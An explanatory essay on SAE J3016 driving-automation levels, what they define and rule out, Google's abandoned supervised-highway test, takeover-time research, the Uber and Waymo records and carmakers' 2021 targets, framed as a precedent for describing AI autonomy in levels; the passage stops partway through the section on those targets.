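# The SAE levels of driving automation as a precedent for describing AI progress in levels of autonomy

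## What the SAE levels define and what they do not claim

SAE J3016 is a technical document that sorts the driving features of cars, trucks and shuttles into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The level depends on which parts of the driving a person does and which parts the system does. SAE International, an association of engineers from the car, commercial-vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued it in January 2014, and its level numbers have since become the usual shorthand for how automated a car is.

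The committee that wrote J3016 intended its levels as a classification, but carmakers, regulators and journalists came to read them as steps towards Level 5. Some people still do. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, Božović (2026) asked what separates the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, from Level 5, and promised to explain why that level is "so hard to achieve". AI laboratories now describe progress in numbered levels too, and some of their scales concern the autonomy of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. How useful the SAE levels are as a precedent depends on what the committee designed them to do, what happened when people used them for other purposes, and how closely supervising an agent resembles supervising a car.

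### The driving task, the domain and the fallback

The committee based the definitions on three kinds of driving effort described in a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding when to overtake. Operational effort consists of the split-second steering and braking corrections that a practised driver makes without thinking.

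The *dynamic driving task* covers the tactical and operational parts of driving but not the strategic part. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition, lists six components of the task: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. Route planning is strategic, so software that only plans routes performs none of the dynamic driving task.

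The SAE levels cover only systems that perform driving tasks on a sustained basis. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver with the same job as before. They also exclude conventional cruise control, because it holds a speed without responding to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control counts as Level 1 because it responds to that car by keeping a gap.

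The *operational design domain* is the conditions in which the maker designed a feature to work, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and location. It can be very narrow. The committee's examples include a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts along a prescribed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

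*Fallback* is the response when the vehicle leaves its domain or when there is a failure in something the driving depends on. A person who performs the fallback can often keep driving. If the car is not fit to drive, the person brings it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A system that performs the fallback always attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, which varies with the failure and the road. The car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or drive itself back to a depot.

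SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. This distinction matters because a system may drive competently on a motorway for hours and still have no reliable way of getting the car to safety when a radar sensor fails.

### Six levels and two large steps

With those terms in hand the levels are short to state. The table follows the committee's own summary.

| Level | Name in J3016 | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Domain |
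|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
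| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels describe features, and only while they are engaged. One car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and it would be at Level 0 whenever the driver had all of them switched off. Strictly, then, there is no such thing as a "Level 3 car", except as a loose way of naming a car that has a Level 3 feature. (A vehicle built to run without a driver on every trip is the special case in which the feature's level and the vehicle's come to the same thing.)

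Level 5 requires a little less than the word "full" suggests. Within its region of the world, the system must manage any road and any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in an ordinary vehicle. It may pull over and wait when there is a white-out snowstorm or the road is flooded. A system that can drive every road in the United States but stops at the Canadian border for legal reasons still qualifies as Level 5.

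The system takes on a little more with each level, but the person's role changes only twice. The person is a driver at Levels 0, 1 and 2, a *fallback-ready user* at Level 3, and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The steps from Level 2 to 3 and from Level 3 to 4 therefore matter far more than the others to the person in the front seat.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who watches the road. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver must supervise the whole time and handle them. At Level 3 the system handles everything inside its domain, and the person may stop watching. This person, the fallback-ready user, must still be *receptive*, which means able to turn their attention to a signal. SAE International distinguishes this from monitoring by pointing out that a person can hear a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without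 having watched it. The usual signal is a *request to intervene*, after which the system can go on driving for at least several seconds. Some failures happen without a request, and the user is expected to respond only to those they can readily feel or notice. They should take over if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, for example, but they are not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

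The committee asks only that the request to take over come in sufficient time for an appropriate response. A definition cannot settle how many seconds a person needs after reading a newspaper for twenty minutes, because that depends on human abilities. Level 3 is based on the assumption that there is a workable answer.

At Level 4 the system performs the fallback, which is a person's job at Level 3. The person in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature may therefore sleep. The car may still sound an alert as its exit approaches, because somebody has to drive the rest of the way, but if nobody responds, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition on its own. In a Level 3 car, a person has to respond to the same alert.

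A Level 3 vehicle may be designed to brake to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lamps as a last resort if the user does not respond to a request to take over. The SAE committee calls this a *failure mitigation strategy* and does not count it towards the vehicle's level. Otherwise a manufacturer could reach Level 4 by having the car stop in live traffic whenever the user fell asleep.

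The other steps change a person's role little by comparison. Between Levels 1 and 2, the driver hands over a second control but still supervises. Between Levels 4 and 5, the passenger's role stays the same, but the car can drive in more places and more kinds of weather.

### From the German categories to the edition of 2021

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) sorted vehicle automation into categories before SAE did, in a report by T. M. Gasser and colleagues, *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*. The report examined what follows legally when a system takes over part of what the law expects of a driver. SAE International records that its task force "largely adopted" the BASt levels. The task force added a sixth level for full automation, which BASt had not described, renamed the others to fit, and added supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task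 and the minimal risk condition. After J3016 appeared, the international association of carmakers, OICA, also adopted the BASt levels, aligned them with SAE's and added the sixth.

*SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (Smith, 2014) introduced the first version as a 12-page information report. Smith, a legal scholar, served on the committee with experts from industry and government. SAE International revised the report in September 2016 (30 pages), June 2018, and April 2021 (41 pages). The revisions kept the core table, and most of the added text defines terms or corrects misreadings of earlier versions. For example, later versions use "operational design domain" in place of the vague term "driving mode". SAE International said the 2018 revision was partly meant to clear up "frequently misunderstood concepts", especially in section 8, and the 2021 preface repeats that phrase.

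*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, gives a kinder account of the same history, though both accounts can be right. It describes how the standard first supplied common terms for technical work and over time made more room for the human roles.

According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main change in 2021 was clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4, along with new terms for remote support. The new text allows a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody in the driver's seat if a fallback-ready user elsewhere can take over wirelessly. Seven years after the first issue, the committee was still working on the boundary that determines whether a person has any duty. Mobility Engineering's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), an interview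 with the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, called the classification "perpetually controversial". Critics outside the committee have proposed rival classifications.

SAE produced the 2021 text jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes a technically equivalent version under the number 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). DIN, the German standards institute, lists a revision project that began in August 2023 and is to produce a different type of document, a technical specification. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO edition as "Current, Under Review", with no replacement, so the definitions of April 2021 are still in force.

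### What the committee ruled out

J3016's warnings about the levels are in Sections 7 and 8, near the back of the document. They are easy to miss because most people encounter the levels as a chart.

Under clause 8.1, J3016 is a naming convention, not a specification. It imposes no requirements, and its levels do not rate how well a system performs. J3016 gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. This feature does not meet the definition of Level 4 and is classified as Level 3, but that classification does not imply that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

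Under clause 8.2, the maker assigns a feature's level rather than measuring it. SAE International holds that no one can specify a complete set of tests for determining the level. The level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do and what role the maker's instructions give the user. Poor performance does not change it. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it and is ready to intervene. Similarly, a fallback-ready user who improperly falls asleep still has that role.

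If the purpose of an SAE level is to specify what a person has to do, rather than to grade how well the system drives, the manufacturer has to set it before the trip begins. A record of good driving could not serve this purpose, because an occupant could not learn from ten thousand uneventful trips whether the system is designed to handle a sensor failure.

The drawback of this arrangement is that a feature's level does not indicate how well it drives, and outsiders will find it hard to contest the level its maker has chosen. No one can determine a level from crash counts or miles driven. A challenge may still be possible, because the remote-desk example in clause 8.1 leaves room for an argument based on how a service actually allocates its roles. If people regularly have to rescue the vehicle, and the operator has planned for them to do so, the feature does not meet the definition of Level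 4.

Clause 8.3 states that the levels are nominal rather than ordinal, and that they are never fractional. A nominal scale names kinds without ranking them, as bus route numbers do. An ordinal scale would also rank them, as finishing places in a race do. SAE International states that the levels imply no hierarchy of merit, technological sophistication or order of deployment, and in particular that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2.

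The SAE levels cannot be fractional because of how their definitions divide up the roles. The driver either has to watch the road or does not, and "Level 2.5" would not tell the driver, who most needs to know, which applies. For the same reason, the committee does not allow a Level 3 feature to be called "partial" Level 4, even if it can reach a minimal risk condition in most foreseeable situations. The industry later coined the term "Level 2+" despite the ban on fractions.

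Clause 8.4 applies the same reasoning to whole levels, making them mutually exclusive. A feature that drives in dense motorway traffic cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4. It is Level 4 only if it can always perform the fallback when needed, and if it relies on a person for this even some of the time, it is Level 3.

Section 7 lists words that the committee wants people to stop using, including "autonomous" and "self-driving." In robotics and AI research, "autonomous" meant that a system had the ability and authority to make decisions independently, and in law autonomy means self-governance, whereas an automated car follows its algorithms and its users' commands. The word then acquired several meanings in popular usage. Some people reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws have defined it to mean roughly Level 3 and above. "Self-driving" can mean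 that no driver is present, that a person is present but not driving, or that a system is performing any part of the driving, which would include adaptive cruise control. The committee objects that people use all such words loosely and often apply them to Level 1 and Level 2 features, which need a driver at every moment.

### Why the number needs the domain

An invented example shows how strict the definitions are and what they leave out. Suppose a maker sells a motorway feature that works at full speed, in mixed traffic and in rain. Over a year, its cars meet 50,000 situations that call for a fallback, such as a dead sensor, a closed carriageway or sudden fog. In 99.9% of them, the system brings the car safely to a stop by itself. In the other 50, the person in the car has to take over.

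That feature is Level 3, not Level 3.9, and the maker may not describe it as nearly Level 4, because neither the maker nor the users can predict which situations the 50 will be. Every user therefore has to stay receptive on every trip, even though most of them will never meet one of those situations.

Another invented example is a Level 4 shuttle that circles a fenced loop in a business park at little more than walking pace, with no other traffic. When anything goes wrong, it stops where it is, which is safe on this loop. Nobody on board has any duty.

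The motorway feature is the more impressive engineering by any ordinary standard. SAE International makes the same comparison with real vehicles. People movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for many decades, but their task is easier than that of a Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, which faces "a significantly higher technological bar".

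Under these definitions, a maker can even raise a feature's level by narrowing the domain where the feature operates. Suppose all 50 awkward cases in the example occur in tunnels, where there is no shoulder to stop on. The maker removes tunnels from the domain, so the car now alerts the person before each tunnel and, if nobody takes over, pulls onto the shoulder and stops. The system now performs every fallback within its domain, which makes the feature Level 4, although it drives on fewer roads than before with much the same software.

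Section 6 of J3016 explains that a system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role are independent, and that the taxonomy deliberately "collapses" them into one set of numbers for simplicity. Except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its operational design domain, a pair that the committee calls a *usage specification*. "Level 4" alone covers valet parking in one garage, high-speed driving on motorways and a taxi service in a city centre. Adding "at low speeds, in designated urban centres" makes the description specific enough to compare with others.

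Even together, the level and the domain are an imperfect guide to a system's ability. A footnote in the same section says that makers may limit a domain for business reasons, such as revenue or managing risk, so a small domain need not mean a weak system. Because the scale combines two axes into one, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 also differs in kind from the earlier steps. Levels 0 to 4 differ in who does what, whereas Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the system can operate.

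### The order that remains

Clause 8.3 is less convincing because other parts of the document treat the levels as a ranking. The committee numbered its categories from 0 to 5, from "no" automation to "full". Clause 8.14, which lists the committee's changes to the German scheme, includes "categorical distinctions that provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". That phrase dates from the first J3016, since OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined*, a trade-press summary of that version, has it almost word for word. Elsewhere the committee writes of "upper" and "lower" levels and of "higher levels of driving automation". Even the clause explaining that levels are not measured assures makers that a Level 5 feature which fails on a particular road would not automatically be "demoted" to Level 4, a word that implies Level 4 ranks below Level 5.

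The committee sorts features by asking whether the system controls either steering or speed, whether it controls both, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether it is limited to a domain. The levels build on one another. A Level 3 system does what a Level 2 system does and also watches the road, and a Level 4 system does all that and performs the fallback. The levels therefore rank how much of the driving the system takes over from a person while it is engaged. In that sense they are ordinal, despite the heading of clause 8.3.

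The body of the clause states only that the levels do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. This claim is narrower than the heading and easier to defend, because a scale can rank systems by the share of the work they do without ranking them in any of those ways. A washing machine does a larger share of the laundry than a surgical robot does of an operation, but nobody concludes that the washing machine is more advanced. Readers who see the numbers 0 to 5 in a chart, however, will assume the other rankings as well. Names or letters would have encouraged this less, though the convenience of the numbers is surely part of why the scheme spread.

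SAE's publicity has added to the confusion about what the levels mean. When SAE International presented a simplified chart for consumers in 2019, it described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy", although J3016 advises against the word "autonomy", and it called J3016 the most-cited reference for the "capabilities" of automated vehicles. Its announcement of the 2021 revision also used "capabilities". The committee uses the word too, when it notes that the entries in its summary table are minimum capabilities for each level. But a minimum capability within a domain the maker chooses is a weak claim, and a general reader will wrongly infer that a company with a Level 4 feature has a better system than a company with a Level 3 feature, and must have passed through Level 3 to get there. Airport shuttles, for example, had reached Level 4 on their enclosed tracks decades before the committee defined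 either level.

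## Google's highway test and Waymo's decision not to rely on a driver

Whether people can supervise a Level 2 system for an hour at a time depends on their attention. Google encountered this problem about a year before SAE issued its levels, when it lent self-driving cars to its employees for their commutes. How they behaved helped persuade the company to give up a motorway product and build cars that never need a driver.

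### The commuters

Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, concentrated on highways between 2011 and 2013, according to the company's written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its engineers modified ordinary cars, first the Toyota Prius and later the Lexus RX450h. In August 2012, Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* announced that team members would soon start commuting in the cars alone instead of in pairs, staying in the driver's seat to take back control if needed. The company hoped the technology would one day let people "be more productive in their cars".

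Google next had volunteers from outside the team, all Google employees, try the system. The fullest early account is Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), which the project published while it was still part of Google. The volunteers drove a Lexus onto the freeway themselves and could switch the system on once they had settled into a lane. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that a camera was filming them.

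Waymo (2019) summarises a speech at the Frankfurt motor show in which John Krafcik, its chief executive, gave more details. Google had planned to sell a motorway system, known internally as "AutoPilot", that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still required them to supervise it. "Dozens" of employees with long commutes agreed to keep their eyes on the road and stay alert. They would lose the car if the cameras caught them breaking the rules.

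The employees liked it. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work because the traffic no longer exhausted her. A man who loved driving his sports car scoffed at the idea at first but changed his mind. He is probably the Porsche owner in *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) who told the project's director, Chris Urmson, that the whole thing was "stupid" and later did not want to give the car back.

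The cameras also recorded volunteers texting, putting on make-up and curling their eyelashes. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop because his phone needed charging. One driver fell asleep at 56 mph (90 km/h). Krafcik said in Frankfurt that the company ended the project because of this last video, after a few weeks of testing. Two years earlier, he had said the decision came "a couple of days" after the nap, Dave (2017) reported for Reuters in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. None of the cars crashed, according to The Irish Times' *Google's new driverless cars*.

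Google then designed a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Astro Teller, who ran the company's experimental division, Google X, explained why at a conference in March 2015. In Scientific American's *Why Some of Google's Coolest Projects Flop Badly*, he says that the team had assumed people would be a reliable backup, but that they stopped being one once they trusted the car. Leaving out the controls was a way to make this "hyper-clear to ourselves".

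### Conflicting dates, numbers and levels

Krafcik, who joined only in 2015, has given two dates for the test. In 2017 he told Business Insider (*Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be*) that Google had learned its lesson in 2012, but in Frankfurt he said "early 2013". People closer to the project suggest the test began in 2012. Teller gave that year, and according to the 2015 post, Google was looking for volunteers in the autumn of 2012. *Dr AutoPilot and Mr Autopilot* (Niedermeyer, 2019) cites a book by Larry Burns, a consultant to the project, which dates the testing to 2012 and the decision to no later than the end of that year. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2014 that the company had changed course "more than a year ago".

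These statements fit a test that began in the autumn of 2012 and perhaps ran into the first months of 2013, and a decision made around the turn of the year or soon after. Krafcik's "few weeks" is a little short for that span, unless the volunteers took turns with the cars. In February 2013, when Edge (2013), in *ELC*, covered a talk by the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, the project had no plans for a product. Chatham still thought the car should hand control back to the person when something blocked its sensors, which was reasonable for a prototype with a trained driver aboard.

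The number of participants is less certain. Vanian reports that Urmson spoke of 140 employees, though Urmson may have meant a different test. That figure fits Krafcik's "dozens", but not the "handful" in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, which retells the Frankfurt speech. Google has not published how many participants misbehaved, or how often.

The sleeping driver is missing from the early accounts. In 2014 Urmson told The Christian Science Monitor's *Google self-driving car* only that the team "saw stuff that made us a little nervous", and the 2015 post mentions "silly behavior" and the laptop. The nap became public in October 2017, when Waymo showed reporters the video. There is no reason to doubt that it happened, but only Krafcik presents it as the moment of decision, and the 2015 post gives another motive, helping people who cannot drive.

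The abandoned product was Level 2 or Level 3, depending on the account. In May 2013 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced its own five-level scheme and gave "the Google car" as an example of Level 3, "limited self-driving automation", in which the driver must be available for occasional control after a comfortable transition time. In 2017 Krafcik described a system that asked drivers to jump in at the sound of an alert, which also suggests Level 3. In 2019 he described a system used with hands off and eyes on the road, which is Level 2 in SAE's later terms.

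Given its remark about productivity, Google may well have hoped to sell something closer to Level 3. But it asked the volunteers for Level 2 supervision, so the test is evidence about Level 2. Only the sleeper would also have broken the rules in a Level 3 car, where the woman with the eyelash curler would have done nothing wrong. The test bears on Level 3 indirectly, because it raises doubts about how quickly a person who has stopped following the traffic can pay attention to it again.

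The test was a weak experiment. Google had no control group of employees driving the same commute by hand, and people also text and put on make-up in ordinary cars. The volunteers worked for the company that made the system and may have trusted it more than strangers would. Most of the details come from a firm that was by then competing with makers of driver-assistance systems, and Krafcik used the story in 2017 to explain why such systems "could be a big problem". Google says it considered features to keep drivers engaged, but no account describes a trial of any, so the test doesn't show whether an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away from the road would have worked.

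The result is more persuasive because the volunteers had signed a promise, knew about the camera, and stood to lose a car they enjoyed. People usually behave better under those conditions than in private, yet these volunteers still looked away within weeks. The test is good evidence that instructions and a promise are not enough to keep drivers attentive, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

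### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the difficulty thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, she observed, and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. After about half an hour, people do a poor job of watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also fade from lack of use, and when they have to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so they need more skill than before.

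Later research separates several processes that Bainbridge's argument treats as one. One is the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events the longer they keep watch. *Death By Uber 3*, Green's essay defending the safety driver in a fatal 2018 crash, gives 25 to 30 minutes as a common estimate of when it sets in. The essay also describes a simulator study by Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation. In her study, the average driver on a dull four-lane road began "checking out" after 20 minutes, and some did so after eight.

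*Situation awareness* is a person's running picture of what is around the car and what will happen next. A driver builds it up by driving, and a supervisor who has been reading a message has to rebuild it before acting. Krafcik said that people in this position "have lost contextual awareness", which is why they can have their hands back on the wheel and still not be ready to drive.

Supervisors' alertness also depends on what they expect the car to do. Green reports an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020) in which people supervised a simulated automated car among pedestrians. In one set of trials, the car missed some of the pedestrians who stepped into the road, and the supervisors stayed alert, braked hard and avoided collisions. In another set, the car stopped correctly for everybody until the last trial, when it failed and most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian. The supervisors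 had learned from the car's good record that they could relax. Rest breaks might help with tiredness, but they would not change that expectation.

The usual name for the combined effect is automation complacency. Green accepts the term only as a label. He objects that the standard definition relies on "self-satisfaction", a state of mind nobody can observe, and so explains nothing. His objection matters in practice because the word "complacency" suggests a fault in the person, while the experiments suggest that most people would respond to a reliable machine in the same way.

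Krafcik concluded that the better a driver-assistance system is, the more people will trust it too much. Jalopnik went further and said that a Level 2 system is either too faulty to be useful or good enough to be dangerous. Jalopnik's conclusion does not quite follow, because a better system also fails less often. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses one mistake in a hundred, so an uncorrected mistake occurs every 100,000 miles. If the maker improves the system tenfold, to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor relaxes and misses one in five, an uncorrected mistake occurs every 50,000 miles and the car has become more dangerous. If the supervisor misses only one in twenty, the interval grows to 200,000 miles and the car has become safer.

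The disagreement is about how fast attention falls as reliability rises, which the videos from Google's test cannot measure. An MIT study found "functional vigilance" among people using Tesla's Autopilot, though Niedermeyer, a critic of Tesla, regards the study as discredited. Cummings, by contrast, told Matousek in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that relying on a person to intervene in anything safety-critical is "a red herring", because people will never do it reliably enough.

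### The cost of a slow response

Takeover studies measure how long people need to resume driving. In most of them, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, often reading or playing a game, until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. The results vary widely with the set-up. Google's 2015 post cites a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. It also cites a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, in which some participants took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel almost 500 metres.

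Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The quickest needed about two seconds and the slowest about 26, and drivers who had been reading generally took longer. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. The mean is only partly reassuring, because a carmaker has to plan for the slowest drivers too. Many studies also stop timing when the driver first touches the wheel or the brake, which can happen well before the driver understands the traffic.

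A car travels a long way during even a modest delay. Merat and Jamson (2009), whose results Green reproduces, compared people who drove a simulator by hand with people who supervised a highly automated car. In one scenario, a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the lane. The supervisors took about 2.4 seconds to respond, compared with about 0.9 for the drivers, even though the session lasted only 40 minutes.

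At 56 mph, the speed of Google's sleeping commuter, a car covers about 25 metres a second. In the extra 1.5 seconds before the brakes come on, it travels about 37 metres further. If both cars then brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, each takes 25² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 45 metres, to stop.

| | Driving by hand | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |
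| Distance before braking | 22 m | 60 m |
| Braking distance | 45 m | 45 m |
| Total | 67 m | 105 m |

If a stationary lorry is 67 metres ahead, the attentive driver stops just short of it. The supervisor starts braking only seven metres before the lorry and hits it at about 51 mph. The delay causes almost all of the harm, because a car loses little speed in the first few metres of braking.

These studies probably overstate how well people supervise automation in everyday driving. The volunteers know they are in an experiment, and they supervise for minutes rather than months. In many of the studies an alarm signals when to act, but a Level 2 driver may get no alarm because the system does not always recognise what it is about to hit. The takeover figures are a better guide to Level 3, where the system must request a takeover in ordinary cases. To sell Level 3 cars, makers had to find conditions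 in which a few seconds' warning was enough.

### Supervision moved to the test drivers

Google's decision meant that its future customers would not have to supervise the car. The company still needed test drivers to do the job that the commuters had failed at, because somebody has to catch a self-driving car's mistakes while engineers are still finding them.

In June 2018 a Waymo test driver also failed to supervise his car. According to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relies on reporting by The Information, he was alone in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan and seemed to doze off after about an hour. His foot touched the accelerator, which turned off the self-driving software. A bell and a second audio alert failed to wake him, and the van hit the central barrier of the freeway near Waymo's office. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had earlier cut the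 number of people in its test cars from two to one, and after the crash it put a second person back on the night shift.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Police found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

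The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had added that delay to prevent needless hard stops. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. The design relied on Vasquez to avoid a crash in those last seconds, but the system didn't warn her until it was too late for her to respond.

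The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The agency wrote that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

Green and the NTSB disagree about Vasquez. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Green replies that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg on that dark road, and that Vasquez could not be expected to match an ordinary driver after driving the same circuit 72 times without such an event. He is arguing her side, and his comparison of a supervisor to a drunk driver is only an analogy. But the experiment by Fu and colleagues gives reason to worry about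 the effect of those 72 uneventful trips, which Uber had arranged.

A company can manage paid supervisors in ways it can't manage customers. It can train them, limit their shifts, put two in a car and dismiss those who look at their phones. Quartz noted that Toyota, Nissan and Ford's partner Argo AI all used two people at the time. Under Waymo's approach, employees supervised the system, and only until it was good enough for the test driver to leave the car. Tesla instead sold supervised driving to the public, under nearly the same name that Google had used.

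### What the choice has produced

Waymo took years to offer a driverless service. It gave its first ride on public roads with nobody at the controls in Austin in 2015. In 2016, several senior people left for companies that hoped to reach the market sooner with partial automation. Waymo began small-scale driverless testing in 2017, but when it opened a taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, backup drivers still sat behind the wheel, as Matousek noted. It did not offer driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020, nearly eight years after the commuter test. It has since extended the service to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

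Waymo's safety record without a driver is the best evidence that its decision worked. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries was also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

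The paper's authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports, though a federal order requires those reports and anyone can read them. Some human crashes are never reported to the police, so the authors raise the human injury rate. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, dropping that correction would lower the 96% only to about 94%. A more serious objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat.

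Waymo's paper covers too few miles to compare death rates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average human driving would be expected to produce fewer than one death in the paper's 56.7 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving without a death falls to 5% after about 3 divided by the rate, or 275 million miles, which is nearly five times the distance in Waymo's paper.

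The comparison also doesn't show whether Google was right to drop AutoPilot, because nobody has run a supervised version of the same car on the same streets. Google built AutoPilot for motorways because they seemed the quick way to market, but the miles in the 2025 paper were driven on ordinary streets. Waymo began carrying the public on motorways without a driver in November 2025, thirteen years after the volunteers began commuting in their Lexuses.

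## Carmakers' dated targets and the Level 3 cars that followed

In the summer of 2016, when Google's project was still years from carrying the public, carmakers began to announce the year their own automated cars would arrive. Ford and BMW both chose 2021 and used SAE levels to describe what they would deliver, but both missed their targets. The Level 3 cars that customers could eventually buy or lease worked mainly in slow motorway traffic, and by the spring of 2026 the two German companies that sold them had decided to stop doing so.

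### Two promises for 2021

On 16 August 2016 Ford announced that it would put a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" into commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. The vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals. The public would be able to buy a self-driving Ford by 2025, according to Motor Authority (2020). Ford planned to triple its test fleet to about 30 cars within the year and double its Silicon Valley team. It also invested in companies working on maps, machine vision and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

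Ford chose Level 4 partly to avoid Level 3. "It's not about level three automation – that would still require a driver," said Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. He was not sure that an inattentive driver could become alert quickly enough in an emergency. Google had the same worry about its commuters. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) adds that Ford had separated this programme from its work on driver assistance. Ford no longer expected to reach a driverless car by improving driver assistance one feature at a time.

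BMW had made its announcement six weeks earlier, together with the chipmaker Intel and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of camera systems for cars. BMW Group (2016) promised to bring "solutions for highly and fully automated driving into series production by 2021". The partners described Level 3 as "eyes off", Level 4 as "mind off", and Level 5, which they called the final stage, as "driver off". A new model, the iNEXT, would be the basis for fleets of driverless cars on motorways and in cities.

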